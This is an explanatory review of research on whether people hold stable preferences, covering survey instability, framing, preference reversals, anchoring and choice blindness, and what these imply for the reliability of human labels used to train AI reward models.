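Political scientists have argued for decades about whether unstable answers conceal stable opinions. Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) used interviews with the same American voters about every two years. On a typical policy issue, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, when random answers would have produced 10. Party loyalty was much more stable than views on any policy. Converse guessed from voting records that 18 members of Congress in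 20 would have kept to their side. He concluded that many voters "simply do not have meaningful beliefs" about major issues (quoted in Zaller and Feldman, 1992). An answer from someone with no opinion is called a non-attitude.

In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, Achen (1975) defended the voters by treating each answer as a true opinion plus error from vague questions and response categories. When he applied this model to Converse's data, he attributed nearly all of the inconsistency to the questions.

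Zaller and Feldman point out that testing such a model takes at least three interviews, because two can't separate real change from random fluctuation. If opinions were drifting, the first and third answers should agree less than answers from consecutive interviews, whereas random error would reduce agreement equally for every pair.

But even if nobody's opinion is drifting, it is hard to tell whether some people have no opinion or everyone expresses an opinion imperfectly. Suppose 70% of voters answer at random and 30% always give the same answer. Then 35% will change sides between two interviews, which is the share Converse found. The same figure results if every voter has a lasting opinion but expresses it only 77% of the time. A third interview wouldn't distinguish these accounts, because both predict the same pattern of agreement among three answers. Ten interviews would distinguish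 them, because about 30% of people would give the same answer every time on the first account and about 8% on the second.

Boerstler and colleagues repeated their kidney questions often enough to see how consistent each person was. On each hard pair, between 15 and 23 people never changed their answer, three or four chose each option about half the time, and the rest were spread in between. So, at least for those questions, people differ in how much they waver, and most of those who waver still favour one answer.

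Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, reject both Converse's explanation and Achen's. In 53 surveys they asked people the same two-option question twice within a few minutes, with other questions in between. Many were choices between two imaginary election candidates. On average 23% of people gave different answers, even though they had learned nothing new in the meantime. In four experiments, improving the wording of standard questions did not significantly change instability.

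Jenke and King argue instead that human thinking is inherently random. To show this, they told people that candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice for them and for the country, and asked them to vote in contests for four offices. Anyone trying to make the best choice each time would pick A in all four, but 45% of people did not. Across eight such experiments, about half of participants departed from a fixed rule. These results may overstate the randomness, because some people might split their votes on purpose as a hedge.

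People change their answers more often when they have less time or the question is harder. When Jenke and King gave people only two seconds to answer, about 50% gave a different answer when asked again, as often as if they had answered at random. With six seconds, the figure fell to 26%. People almost never changed their answer to a question about their gender, but 53% changed their answer to a long question about environmental regulation. That question had seven possible answers, however, so a person could change her answer without changing sides.

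On a common scale, the results for two-sided questions look like this:

| Question | Time between answers | Two answers disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Easy kidney pairs (Boerstler and colleagues, second study) | Up to two weeks | 2% at most |
| Hard kidney pairs (same study) | Up to two weeks | 12–24% |
| Sacrificial dilemmas | About a week | 8–20% |
| Mostly imaginary candidates (Jenke and King) | Minutes | 23% |
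| Policy issues (Converse) | About two years | 35% |

The kidney figures were converted from the rate at which people departed from their usual answer. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but people gave a different answer about as often after a few minutes as after a week or two. Most short-term changes in answers are therefore probably not changes of mind.

### Willingness to take risks

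Economists and psychologists measure people's appetite for risk in three main ways. They ask people how willing they are to take risks, ask how often they do risky things such as drinking, or watch them choose between gambles in an experiment. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 358 such measures, using data from 579,114 people.

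They separated noise from change by looking at how the correlation between two answers falls as the interval grows. If risk preferences change slowly, the correlation for a very short interval is limited only by noise. They call this limit the measure's reliability:

| Type of measure | Reliability |
|---|---|
| How willing people say they are to take risks | 0.61 |
| How often people say they do risky things | 0.60 |
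| Choices in gambles and similar tasks | 0.25 |

The averages for the second type combine very different figures, from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical risks. The low figure for gambles is awkward for economists, who have long trusted choices with money at stake more than what people say about themselves. But the figure could be low even if people don't choose at random. Bagaïni and colleagues suggest that a highly structured task may lead everyone to behave alike, which lowers the correlation for the reason explained earlier. Skill with numbers can also affect the results. A gambling task also samples only a few minutes of a person's behaviour, whereas someone who describes herself as cautious is summing up years of experience.

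The three types of measure also correlate only weakly with one another. Bagaïni and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.17 between any two measures, and of about 0.1 or less between measures of different types. Noise explains some of this weakness, but not most of it. Given the reliabilities in the table, a self-rating and a gambling task that measured exactly the same trait would have a correlation of about 0.39.

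A system that learned someone's appetite for risk from her bets might therefore learn little about how she would want it to invest her pension. She may have no single attitude to risk, only separate attitudes to money, health and so on. Or she may have a single attitude that the tasks measure poorly. Even if she gave the same answers every time, that would not settle which is true, because a person can be consistent within each setting and still differ between settings.

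These results cover risk but not patience. Published estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely. Unstable answers may explain some of that variation, but so may differences between people or methods.

### What asking again can repair

Asking the same question several times filters out noise well when a preference is strong. If someone picks tea 90% of the time, the majority of three answers will be tea 97% of the time. If they pick it only 60% of the time, the majority of nine answers will be tea just 73% of the time. If a task such as choosing between gambles has a reliability of 0.25, averaging nine independent sessions would raise it to 0.75.

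Unfortunately, the close calls on which people waver are also the choices that reveal most about their preferences. Anyone would give a kidney to a patient who gains 20 years rather than an otherwise identical one who gains five, so that answer reveals little about a particular person. Her answers to hard pairs show how she trades years of life against time on the waiting list. Boerstler and colleagues add that a near-tie for the person choosing still matters to the two patients. If she picks one patient five times out of nine, the system could report that she has no clear preference instead of treating the majority as her considered view.

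Developers also have to decide whether to repeat questions or ask about new cases. A model can average out noise across different questions that depend on the same priorities, so developers don't need to repeat every question. But without some repeats, they can't tell whether a prediction failed because the model was wrong or because the person wavered. Repeats on the same day give the best estimate of noise, as long as people don't remember their first answers, and repeats over months or years are better for detecting drift.

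Asking people again doesn't remove steady biases, such as those caused by a question's wording, and it can also change how they decide. Some of the kidney participants simplified how they decided as the sessions went on, and the fifth session can't show how they would have answered without the first four.

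## How far do preferences depend on the way they are asked for?

Researchers ask for the same preference in two ways to find out whether the way a question is asked changes the answer. Repeating one question shows only how consistently people answer it. When the answers to the two versions differ systematically, many psychologists conclude that people had no existing preference to report and formed one while answering.

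Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, contrasts this view with one in which values exist, as body temperature does, and people report them with some error. He argues that people do not read their preferences off a "master list" when the options are important, complex or unfamiliar. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1992), in *Behavioral Decision Research*, also treat choice as constructive. Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998), in *Constructive consumer choice processes*, give as a reason that people can process only so much information, so they use whichever shortcut suits the task, such as going by the most important feature or starting from a number and adjusting it.

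### Saving 200 or losing 400

In the best-known example, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981), a disease will kill 600 people if nobody acts. One group of participants chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. Another group chose between 400 people dying for certain and a two-in-three chance of all 600 dying. The options are the same in both versions, but 72% of the first group chose the certain option, compared with 22% of the second.

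As with other steady biases, more data would not help a learner that had only one version. With 10,000 answers to the first version instead of about 150, the standard error would fall from 3.6 percentage points to 0.4, but the estimate would stay near 72%. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to those answers would score the certain option 0.94 above the gamble, while one fitted just as precisely to the second version would score it 1.27 below. If the two versions were mixed equally, 47% of answers would favour the certain option and the scores would differ by only 0.12, so the options would look almost equally good even though each group had a clear favourite.

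The effect is real but probably smaller than it first seemed. The Many Labs project repeated the experiment in 2014 with over 6,000 people and found a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, roughly half the original figure. That is still enough to turn a 62% majority for one option into a 62% majority for the other. A 1998 meta-analysis by Anton Kühberger, which covered many other framing tasks, found an average effect of about 0.3 standard deviations.

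Researchers also disagree about whether the two versions are equivalent. "200 people will be saved" might mean *at least* 200. David Mandel reported in 2014 that the effect vanished when the wording said "exactly", but the research blog Data Colada found that it remained. The effect can also disappear when the gamble's description leaves out the outcome in which nobody is saved (or nobody dies). Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, concludes that framing effects reveal adaptive mental processes and not simply irrationality. For instance, someone who describes a programme by the lives it saves may be hinting that it is a good one, and taking the hint can be sensible. Even so, a learner that recorded only whether people chose the certain option or the gamble would miss why they chose it.

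### Choosing a bet and naming its price

A preference reversal occurs when someone chooses one option over another but puts a higher price on the one they rejected. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, predicted such reversals from their earlier finding that people attend more to the chances when choosing and more to the money when pricing. They paired a likely but modest win (the "P bet") with an unlikely but large one (the "$ bet"). In one pair, the P bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the $ bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average, the two bets are worth almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94.

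Students first chose between the bets in each pair and later priced each bet separately:

| Experiment | Students analysed | Price requested | Chose the P bet but priced the $ bet higher | Chose the $ bet but priced the P bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary bets | 173 | Lowest selling price | 83% | 6% |
| Imaginary bets | 66 | Highest buying price | 51% | 27% |
| Real bets | 14 | Lowest selling price | 56% | 11% |

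Each percentage is a share of the times students chose that bet. Buying prices produced fewer reversals of the predicted kind, mainly because students overpriced the $ bets less when they imagined paying for them.

Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether carelessness could explain the pattern. They supposed that a student truly prefers the P bet with probability p, and makes slips at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. The observed proportions imply that p(1 − p) is roughly 0.3 in all three experiments, but it cannot exceed 0.25, so no value of p fits. This test assumes that slips are equally common whichever bet a student prefers, and a more flexible model of error might fit the data. However, students who reversed did not seem to find the two bets almost equally attractive. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated their preference for the P bet at 3.10 on average, compared with 3.06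 for students who both chose it and priced it higher.

In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to show that the finding was irrelevant to economics. They listed 13 possible explanations, including weak incentives, bargaining habits and psychologists provoking peculiar behaviour, and designed their experiments to rule these out. People who chose the P bet priced the $ bet higher 56% of the time when no money depended on their answers, and 70% of the time when money did.

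Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino too. Slovic reports that for one pair of bets, 87% of those who chose the P bet put a higher price on the other bet. The effect has replicated well since. Alós-Ferrer and Ritschel, in *Attention and salience in preference reversals* (2022), found reversal rates of 67% to 70% in an online experiment and 60% to 63% in a laboratory experiment.

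### Why no single scale fits

One of the students in the experiment with real bets chose between these two:

- Bet A: 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600 points, otherwise lose 150.
- Bet B: 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points, otherwise lose 100.

According to the interview transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic made available, he chose B all three times. He priced A at 500, 650 and finally 550 points, and B at 400 every time. Suppose a scale v gives the value to him of any bet or sum of points. Using his final prices,

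1. v(A) = v(550 points), from his price for A;
2. v(B) = v(400 points), from his price for B;
3. v(B) > v(A), from his choice.

It follows that v(400 points) > v(550 points), so he would rather have 400 points than 550. If he prefers more points to fewer, changing the shape of the scale can't remove this contradiction.

He could also lose points indefinitely. He should be willing to buy A for 550 points, swap it for B, and sell B for 400. He is then back to owning neither bet, but has 150 fewer points. The experimenters interviewed 11 students who had reversed. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after hearing about this "money pump", and two refused to change anything.

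A few answers from one student could still be a fluke. In *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) asked 184 people to choose eight times between an 80% chance of £12 and a 25% chance of £50, and to price each bet four times. Eighty-five gave the £50 bet a median price above £12, yet chose the £12 bet all eight times.

Since £12 for certain is better than an 80% chance of it, any single scale that respects their prices must put the £50 bet higher. On the Bradley–Terry model, each choice of the £12 bet is then less likely than not, and the probability of eight in a row is below 1 in 256. Fewer than one person in the whole sample should have done this. (The calculation treats the eight choices as independent. Some people may have remembered their earlier answers, but that would not explain why so many settled on the bet they had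 priced lower.)

Loomes and Pogrebna also offered each bet against various certain sums, and used those choices to estimate the sum that each person found as good as the bet. The averages were:

| Bet | Value implied by choices | Price people stated |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of £12 | £8.18 | £8.87 |
| 25% chance of £50 | £6.55 | £18.32 |

People's prices for the £50 bet had a rank correlation of 0.92 with their prices for a similar long shot, but only 0.17 with the values implied by their own choices about the £50 bet. A developer who collected only prices would see consistent answers and have no reason to suspect that choices would imply different values.

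### What changes between the two questions?

Slovic describes an experiment, published in 1990, in which he, Tversky and Kahneman tried to find the source of the reversals. They added a guaranteed sum of money between the prices a person had given the two bets, and asked her to choose between it and each bet. Choices that go in a circle show intransitive preferences, while choosing the sum over a bet she priced above it shows that she overpriced the bet, judged by her own choices. Only 10% of the reversals involved circular choices, and overpricing of the long shot alone accounted for nearly two-thirds.

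Their explanation is that people give more weight to features expressed in the same units as the answer, so a request for a price draws attention to the money. As this predicts, reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were non-cash items such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners.

The same thing happens without gambling. In another of their experiments, 74% of people chose $1,600 in a year and a half over $2,500 in five years, but 75% put a higher present price on the $2,500. For someone who discounts the future at a constant rate, the earlier payment is worth more only if that rate is above about 14% a year. A learner that needs someone's discount rate to infer her other preferences would therefore get a different rate depending on whether it asked her to choose or to name a price.

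Public policy raises the same difficulty. Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic asked people about two road safety programmes, one that would cut annual deaths to 500 at a cost of $55 million and another that would cut them to 570 for $12 million. When asked to choose, 67% picked the more expensive programme. Other participants saw the same figures with one missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally good. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the more expensive programme. That programme saves 70 more lives for an extra $43 million, so choosing it means valuing a life at more than about $610,000. Most people therefore seem to value a life at more than that when they choose, and at less when they fill in a blank. Slovic and his colleagues suggest that when people choose, they favour the option that does better on the feature they consider most important,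 here the number of deaths, because that choice is easy to justify.

One student in the 1971 experiment said that a bet's worth changed when "it wasn't being compared with something". Yet Alós-Ferrer and Ritschel found that allowing this comparison, by showing people both bets while they priced one, did not reduce reversals, even though eye-tracking confirmed that people looked at the other bet. López-Pérez and Spiegelman (2024), in *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals*, similarly found that making the other bet easier to remember did not reduce reversals.

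Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) offer an explanation that is more compatible with stable values. They compared the prices people put on bets with ratings of how attractive the bets are, which can also rank bets in opposite orders. Under certain conditions, the same underlying values for chances and prizes explained both, as long as people multiplied them when pricing and added them when rating. For the bets in Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment, multiplying the chance by the prize gives 0.8 × 12 = 9.6 for the safer bet and 0.25 × 50 = 12.5 for the long shot. Suppose a person's rating instead adds 20 times the chance to 0.2 times the prize in pounds. The safer bet then gets 16 + 2.4 = 18.4 and the long shot gets 5 + 10 = 15, so the ranking reverses.

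If this account is right, a learner could combine both kinds of answer to estimate how much someone cares about chances and prizes. It would still have to decide whether multiplying or adding expresses what she wants.

### Arbitrary anchors

Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec argued in 2003 that the prices people are willing to pay can be orderly relative to one another even when they start from an arbitrary number. They showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each one for a number of dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that they might have to buy. Those whose digits were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet over 95% of the students offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball,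 and more for a fine wine than for an ordinary one.

In another of their experiments, students said how much they would need to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. Those who had first considered an offer of 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, and those who had first considered 10 cents asked for about 40. Both groups asked for more when the noise lasted longer. Someone who saw only that the payments rose with duration would have thought the students knew what their comfort was worth.

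Later studies have found weaker effects. Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment in 2014 and found a much smaller, statistically insignificant difference. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Maniadis found only weak anchoring for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. A 2021 meta-analysis by Maniadis and others still found a moderate effect on average. So anchoring is real, but the keyboard figures are a poor guide to its usual size.

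Anchors also distort comparisons less than prices. An anchor that raises every price leaves the ranking of the goods intact, and the overall level of the scores doesn't matter in a reward model fitted to comparisons. This is one reason to ask people which of two things they prefer instead of what each is worth. Asking for comparisons doesn't protect against framing, however, because framing changes the ranking.

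### Defending a choice one did not make

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. In a few trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had *rejected*, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at the time in only about 13% of cases, and in no more than about 26% even when counting those who said afterwards that they had suspected something. Some explained their "choice" by features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. Participants were no more likely to notice the swap when the two faces looked less alike.

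The researchers call this choice blindness. In a later supermarket experiment with jam and tea, shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps. Other laboratories have found choice blindness with other materials, though detection rates vary a lot. Researchers have since tried similar swaps on people who label AI outputs.

Secretly altering people's answers can also shift their political views, which should be harder to manipulate than a choice between faces. That choice is not very important, and a participant might go along with a stranger's mistake out of politeness. Before the Swedish general election of 2010, Hall, Johansson and colleagues asked voters about issues that divided the two main coalitions, then secretly altered their answers to put them in the opposite camp. The voters detected no more than 22% of the altered answers, and 92% accepted the overall political score. Asked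 again how they would vote, 48% were willing to consider switching coalitions, whereas ordinary polls put the share of voters open to switching at 10% at most. In a later experiment, members of the same group found that such changes in attitude could last at least a week.

These results weaken one way of checking a preference, which is to ask the person to explain it. If people can explain choices they never made, a fluent explanation is poor evidence that a recorded choice was theirs. The results do not show that the original answers were random. A voter could have real reasons for an answer, forget it, and then find good reasons for the opposite answer, because many political questions have good arguments on both sides.

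### The case for stable preferences

Plott, whose own experiment had failed to get rid of preference reversals, later defended the idea of stable preferences with his "discovered preference hypothesis". He argued in 1996 that people's first answers in an unfamiliar task are impulsive, and that practice, feedback and incentives lead them to discover what they want. If he is right, early experiments are poor evidence of people's tastes.

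There is good evidence that experience reduces preference reversals. Slovic reports that economists eventually eliminated them in market experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Less experience had a smaller effect in Kim and Hoffman's *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, where people watched the lotteries play out before making any decisions. This reduced the usual reversals, but they remained more common than the opposite kind.

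Familiarity also helps in ordinary markets. In a 2003 study, List gave people at a sports-card show one of two similar collectibles at random and offered to exchange it for the other. If people's preferences did not depend on which item they already had, about half should have swapped. Fewer than a quarter of ordinary visitors did, compared with nearly half of professional dealers.

However, a market may also change what people want. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden found in 2003 that participants in repeated auctions adjusted their bids towards the prices they had seen, even though those prices carried no information about how much they would enjoy the item. Agreement at the end of an experiment could therefore mean that people discovered their preferences or that they acquired new ones. Plott's conditions are also missing from many of the most important decisions. Few people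 choose a career or a cancer treatment often enough, or get feedback soon enough, to learn from their mistakes.

Some constructed preferences also fade by themselves. Simon et al. (2008) studied how people's preferences shift as they make a decision, and found that the shifts had disappeared a week later in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. They interpret this as evidence that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand. But the preferences returned to a baseline, so the participants must have had some fairly stable attitudes to begin with.

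George Stigler and Gary Becker went further in 1977, proposing that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and explain differences in behaviour by differences in prices, incomes and accumulated experience. For example, someone who listens to a lot of music comes to enjoy it more because she has learned how to appreciate it. The advantage of this research strategy is that economists can't explain every puzzle by saying that tastes have changed. It is harder to apply to the disease problem, where neither prices nor incomes differ between the two versions. A follower of Stigler and Becker could say that thinking takes effort, which people save by answering the question in the terms provided. Lichtenstein and Slovic also thought that such shortcuts might be efficient in everyday life, where nobody designs the options to exploit them. But then the learner sees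 the results of the shortcut, and still has to work out the taste behind it.

The evidence on transitivity is more favourable to stable preferences. Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued in 2011 that earlier reports of circular preferences had not allowed properly for randomness. Suppose a person always acts on *some* ranking of A, B and C, but not always the same one. Because each of these rankings is transitive, her choice probabilities must satisfy

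P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

If someone's choices come from a mixture of rankings, the probability that she chooses A over B, plus the probability that she chooses B over C, minus the probability that she chooses A over C, can be at most 1. If she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A 75% of the time each, the total is 0.75 + 0.75 − 0.25 = 1.25, so no mixture of rankings fits. Regenwetter and colleagues had 18 people make each of a series of choices 20 times, and found that almost everyone stayed within limits of this kind, allowing for sampling error. Michael Birnbaum has objected that their test treats repeated answers as independent, which they may not be.

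Passing this test shows a weaker kind of consistency than a reward model needs. If the person makes each choice in the same cycle 60% of the time instead of 75%, the left side is 0.8, so she passes. But her choices still form a cycle, which the Bradley–Terry model cannot fit.

When Loomes and Pogrebna compared people's direct choices with values inferred from their other choices, only 13 of the 184 participants showed a reversal. When they used stated prices instead, 118 did. So people can choose consistently and price consistently without having a single ranking that covers both.

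### Which answer counts?

When two equivalent questions get different answers, a learner can keep whatever the answers have in common. Suppose Anna's figures for the 25% chance of £50 match the averages, so her choices imply a value of £6.55 but she prices it at £18.32. An assistant could safely turn down an offer of £4 for the bet on her behalf, and accept an offer of £25. For an offer of £12, her answers conflict, and the assistant has no good grounds for acting without asking her. The resulting incomplete ranking is less convenient than a score for everything, but the experiments suggest that much of the ranking would survive. Loomes and Pogrebna's participants reliably preferred better bets to worse ones, and Ariely's students nearly all preferred the keyboard to the trackball.

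The learner can also model each kind of question and predict both answers. This is enough if the aim is prediction. A shop that wants to know what Anna will buy should ask her under conditions like those in the shop, with the same products side by side. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, likewise say that the right way to measure a preference depends on whether the aim is to predict behaviour or to design something, such as a policy.

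Even if we can predict both of Anna's answers, we still don't know which one to act on. In Mindermann and Armstrong's terms, the way she responds to each question is part of her planner. We could treat her choices as correct and her prices as inflated, or her prices as correct and her choices as mistaken, and either interpretation would fit everything she does. Economists usually favour choices because their theories start from choices. Loomes and Pogrebna follow this convention when they call a bet "overvalued", but they say they are agnostic about which answer reveals a true preference, if either does.

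Anna could settle the matter herself if someone showed her both answers. Nine of the 11 students whom Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed changed at least one answer, but the interviewers became more and more directive with those who resisted, so some of the changes may have been concessions to the interviewer. One student who kept his answers described choosing and pricing as "two different models" and saw no need to reconcile them for ordinary betting. That seems reasonable for a single bet, but he would need to choose between the models if he wanted someone else to manage all his bets.

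Payne and colleagues compare measuring preferences to architecture rather than archaeology, because the person asking helps to build what she finds. They propose a "building code" of good practice for avoiding known faults. *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* applied this idea with two managers of oyster habitats, who trained in the method before using it on their own problem. Their answers appeared free of the tendency to overweight the most important feature when choosing. This is promising, but the sample is very small, and the procedure relies on a prior judgement that this tendency is a fault.

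Slovic cites the philosopher Douglas MacLean on a similar difficulty in medicine. Doctors are supposed to provide information and let the patient decide, but if the way they describe a treatment helps create the patient's preference, they can't stay neutral. MacLean concludes that doctors should consciously accept their role in shaping preferences and avoid dominating the patient, which takes more conversation than the usual consent form involves.

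Developers who train reward models face the same problem, but they talk much less with the people whose preferences they collect. When they show labellers two answers side by side, they have already decided to rely on choices rather than prices or ratings. If labellers behave like the people who judged the road safety programmes, they will favour the answer that does better on whichever quality seems most important, and may give the other qualities less weight than they themselves think is right. Developers can check for this by asking labellers to judge some of the same answers in another form, such as ratings. Where the results differ, developers can ask the people affected which trade-off they endorse, or have the system leave the question open.

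## How reliable are the human judgements used to train AI models?

Developers usually collect only one label for each pair of answers, so they can't tell whether the same person would give that label again. For years, their main evidence of reliability was how often two people agreed. In 2026 researchers published more direct tests. They compared people's repeated ratings, secretly swapped people's choices and deliberately corrupted labels.

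### Agreement between labellers

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports some of the earliest figures on how often people agree in these judgements. People picked the best of four texts, so guessing would give 25% agreement. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, and with their hired labellers 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task.

Later projects mostly asked people to choose between two outputs, so random guessing would produce 50% agreement. Labellers agreed on the better summary 72% of the time in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the figure was 73% among the labellers who produced the training data and 77% in a separate group. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time, according to *Training a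 Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022).

If there is a better answer, individual labels are right more often than these figures suggest. Two labellers who each pick it 83% of the time, and whose errors are independent, will agree 72% of the time (0.83² + 0.17²). In the summarisation project, taking the majority label of three people raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If errors were independent and the researchers erred as often as the labellers, agreement would rise to 78%. Much of the disagreement therefore averaged out, whether it came from carelessness or from differences in taste.

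Some disagreement between raters comes from the question they are asked. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.7% of the time when they made one overall judgement, but 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when they judged the two separately. People who see the same faults in an answer may still weigh them differently.

Ties also make disagreement look worse than it is. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared the verdicts of trained in-house labellers and members of the public on 209 pairs of answers, where both groups could call a pair equal. They gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people who compared research ideas gave the same verdict 44% of the time but contradicted each other only 10% of the time. When developers force a choice, many of these near-ties are decided by chance.

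Conflict between labellers is more common in some data sets. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) classed labellers' preferences as diverging on 24% of the 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2. However, three to five people judged each pair, which made conflict more likely.

### Four types of response

Agreement rates don't show whether a label expresses a preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should settle this before they decide how to combine labels. They distinguish four types of response, here with examples of scores out of 100 that one person gave to the same reply:

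| Type | What happens | Example | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference but has to answer | A routine greeting: 10, 50 and 100 | Drop it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | She forms a view from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
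| Measurement artefact | She misreads the task or the reply | A reply that just repeats the question: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen labellers |
| Genuine preference | She has a real view, though perhaps not a settled one | A reply that agrees with a political opinion: 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

One proposed way to test the reliability of human judgements is to ask people again at another time, in different words or in a different order. But these checks don't show whether labellers interpret the question in the same way. If one labeller takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean supportive, both can be perfectly consistent while answering different questions.

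### Testing the same person twice

Ghafouri and colleagues first looked at PRISM, a data set that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Its 1,500 participants chatted with language models and rated the replies by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a hidden score from 1 to 100. Of 683 pairs of ratings, each given by the same person to near-identical prompts, 136 (19.9%) differed by at least 15 points.

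This does not mean that people contradicted themselves a fifth of the time, because only 65 of the 136 pairs involved the same reply word for word. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and someone who scores two different replies differently is expressing a preference. Calculating a rate of contradiction would also require knowing how many identical replies received similar scores.

Some of the 65 may not be repeat judgements either. After the opening turn, PRISM showed people two replies from the same model, which could be identical. One pair in the analysis consists of two copies of a reply about tips for investing money, rated 100 and 50. A model is unlikely to have written that reply word for word in two separate conversations. If the copies appeared side by side, the participant may have moved the sliders apart because she thought she had to pick one.

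Ghafouri and colleagues classified only the 44 pairs in which the model was also the same. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four artefacts and one a genuine but unsettled preference. Because they chose these cases for being inconsistent, we can't infer how common each type is among ordinary labels. The classification also depends on their own judgement. For example, they call wavering over a greeting a non-attitude because they can't think of any preference that would explain it.

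Their second test concerned wording. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar requests among these, and 240 (35.7%) of the 673 pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points. But by their own analysis, four of the seven pairs differed in substance. In one pair, for example, one request asked for pupils' personal details and the other asked only how a school records grades. About 106 of the 240 differences came from people who rated the worse request more than 15 points higher, as Ghafouri and colleagues thought they should.

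The three pairs that they considered equivalent are a fairer test:

| Subject of both requests | Ratings over 30 points apart | Average, first wording | Average, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5% | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Looking for security flaws in an app | 22% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 24% | 79.6 | 64.7 |

In the security pair, people's differences cancelled out and the average barely moved. In the reactor pair, raters judged the first wording 15 points worse on average, and adding raters would not remove that gap. Whether the gap is a mistake depends on whether the two requests are equivalent, which a single researcher decided.

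### Do inconsistent raters change the verdict?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that dropping inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of the PluriHarms requests. Here, inconsistency instead means the variance of a person's ratings within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, divided by the variance of random selections of her ratings. Li and colleagues had deliberately varied the requests from harmless to extreme. A rater who distinguishes mild self-harm requests from dangerous ones therefore counts as less consistent than one who rates them all at 90 and gets a ratio of zero, though the first rater may be more careful.

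The reversed verdicts come from simulated panels of five raters. Panels drawn from the more consistent half of raters reversed the overall verdict on 17 of the 150 requests, or 11%. Panels from the less consistent half reversed it on another 11 requests, and the published 18.6% seems to combine both counts. Nearly two-thirds of the requests were also deliberately borderline, so a small shift could move them across the midpoint.

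Ghafouri and colleagues did not retrain a reward model, and they leave open whether filtering raters would improve one. In the summarisation project, leaving out labellers with poor agreement did not make the reward model more accurate.

A small experiment in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tests repetition more cleanly. Ten people compared pairs of AI answers to their own questions, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Some of the rest may have been changes to "about the same" rather than reversals. The tea-lover from earlier, who has coffee one morning in five, would choose the same drink on any two mornings about as often. Labels this consistent contain plenty of information, but a single label would misreport the person's usual preference at least one time in five.

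### Swapped answers

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapted the choice-blindness experiment to AI labelling. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers and explained some of their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one". Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%).

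As in the earlier experiments, failing to notice a swap doesn't show that the original choice was wrong. The page showed only one answer, so participants had to remember an unfamiliar text to notice the swap. In 34.5% of cases, the participant's explanation fitted the answer she had originally chosen, even though she was looking at the other one. In 21% of cases it fitted the answer shown, and in most of the rest it was too vague to tell. So at least some participants still had their original reasons in mind.

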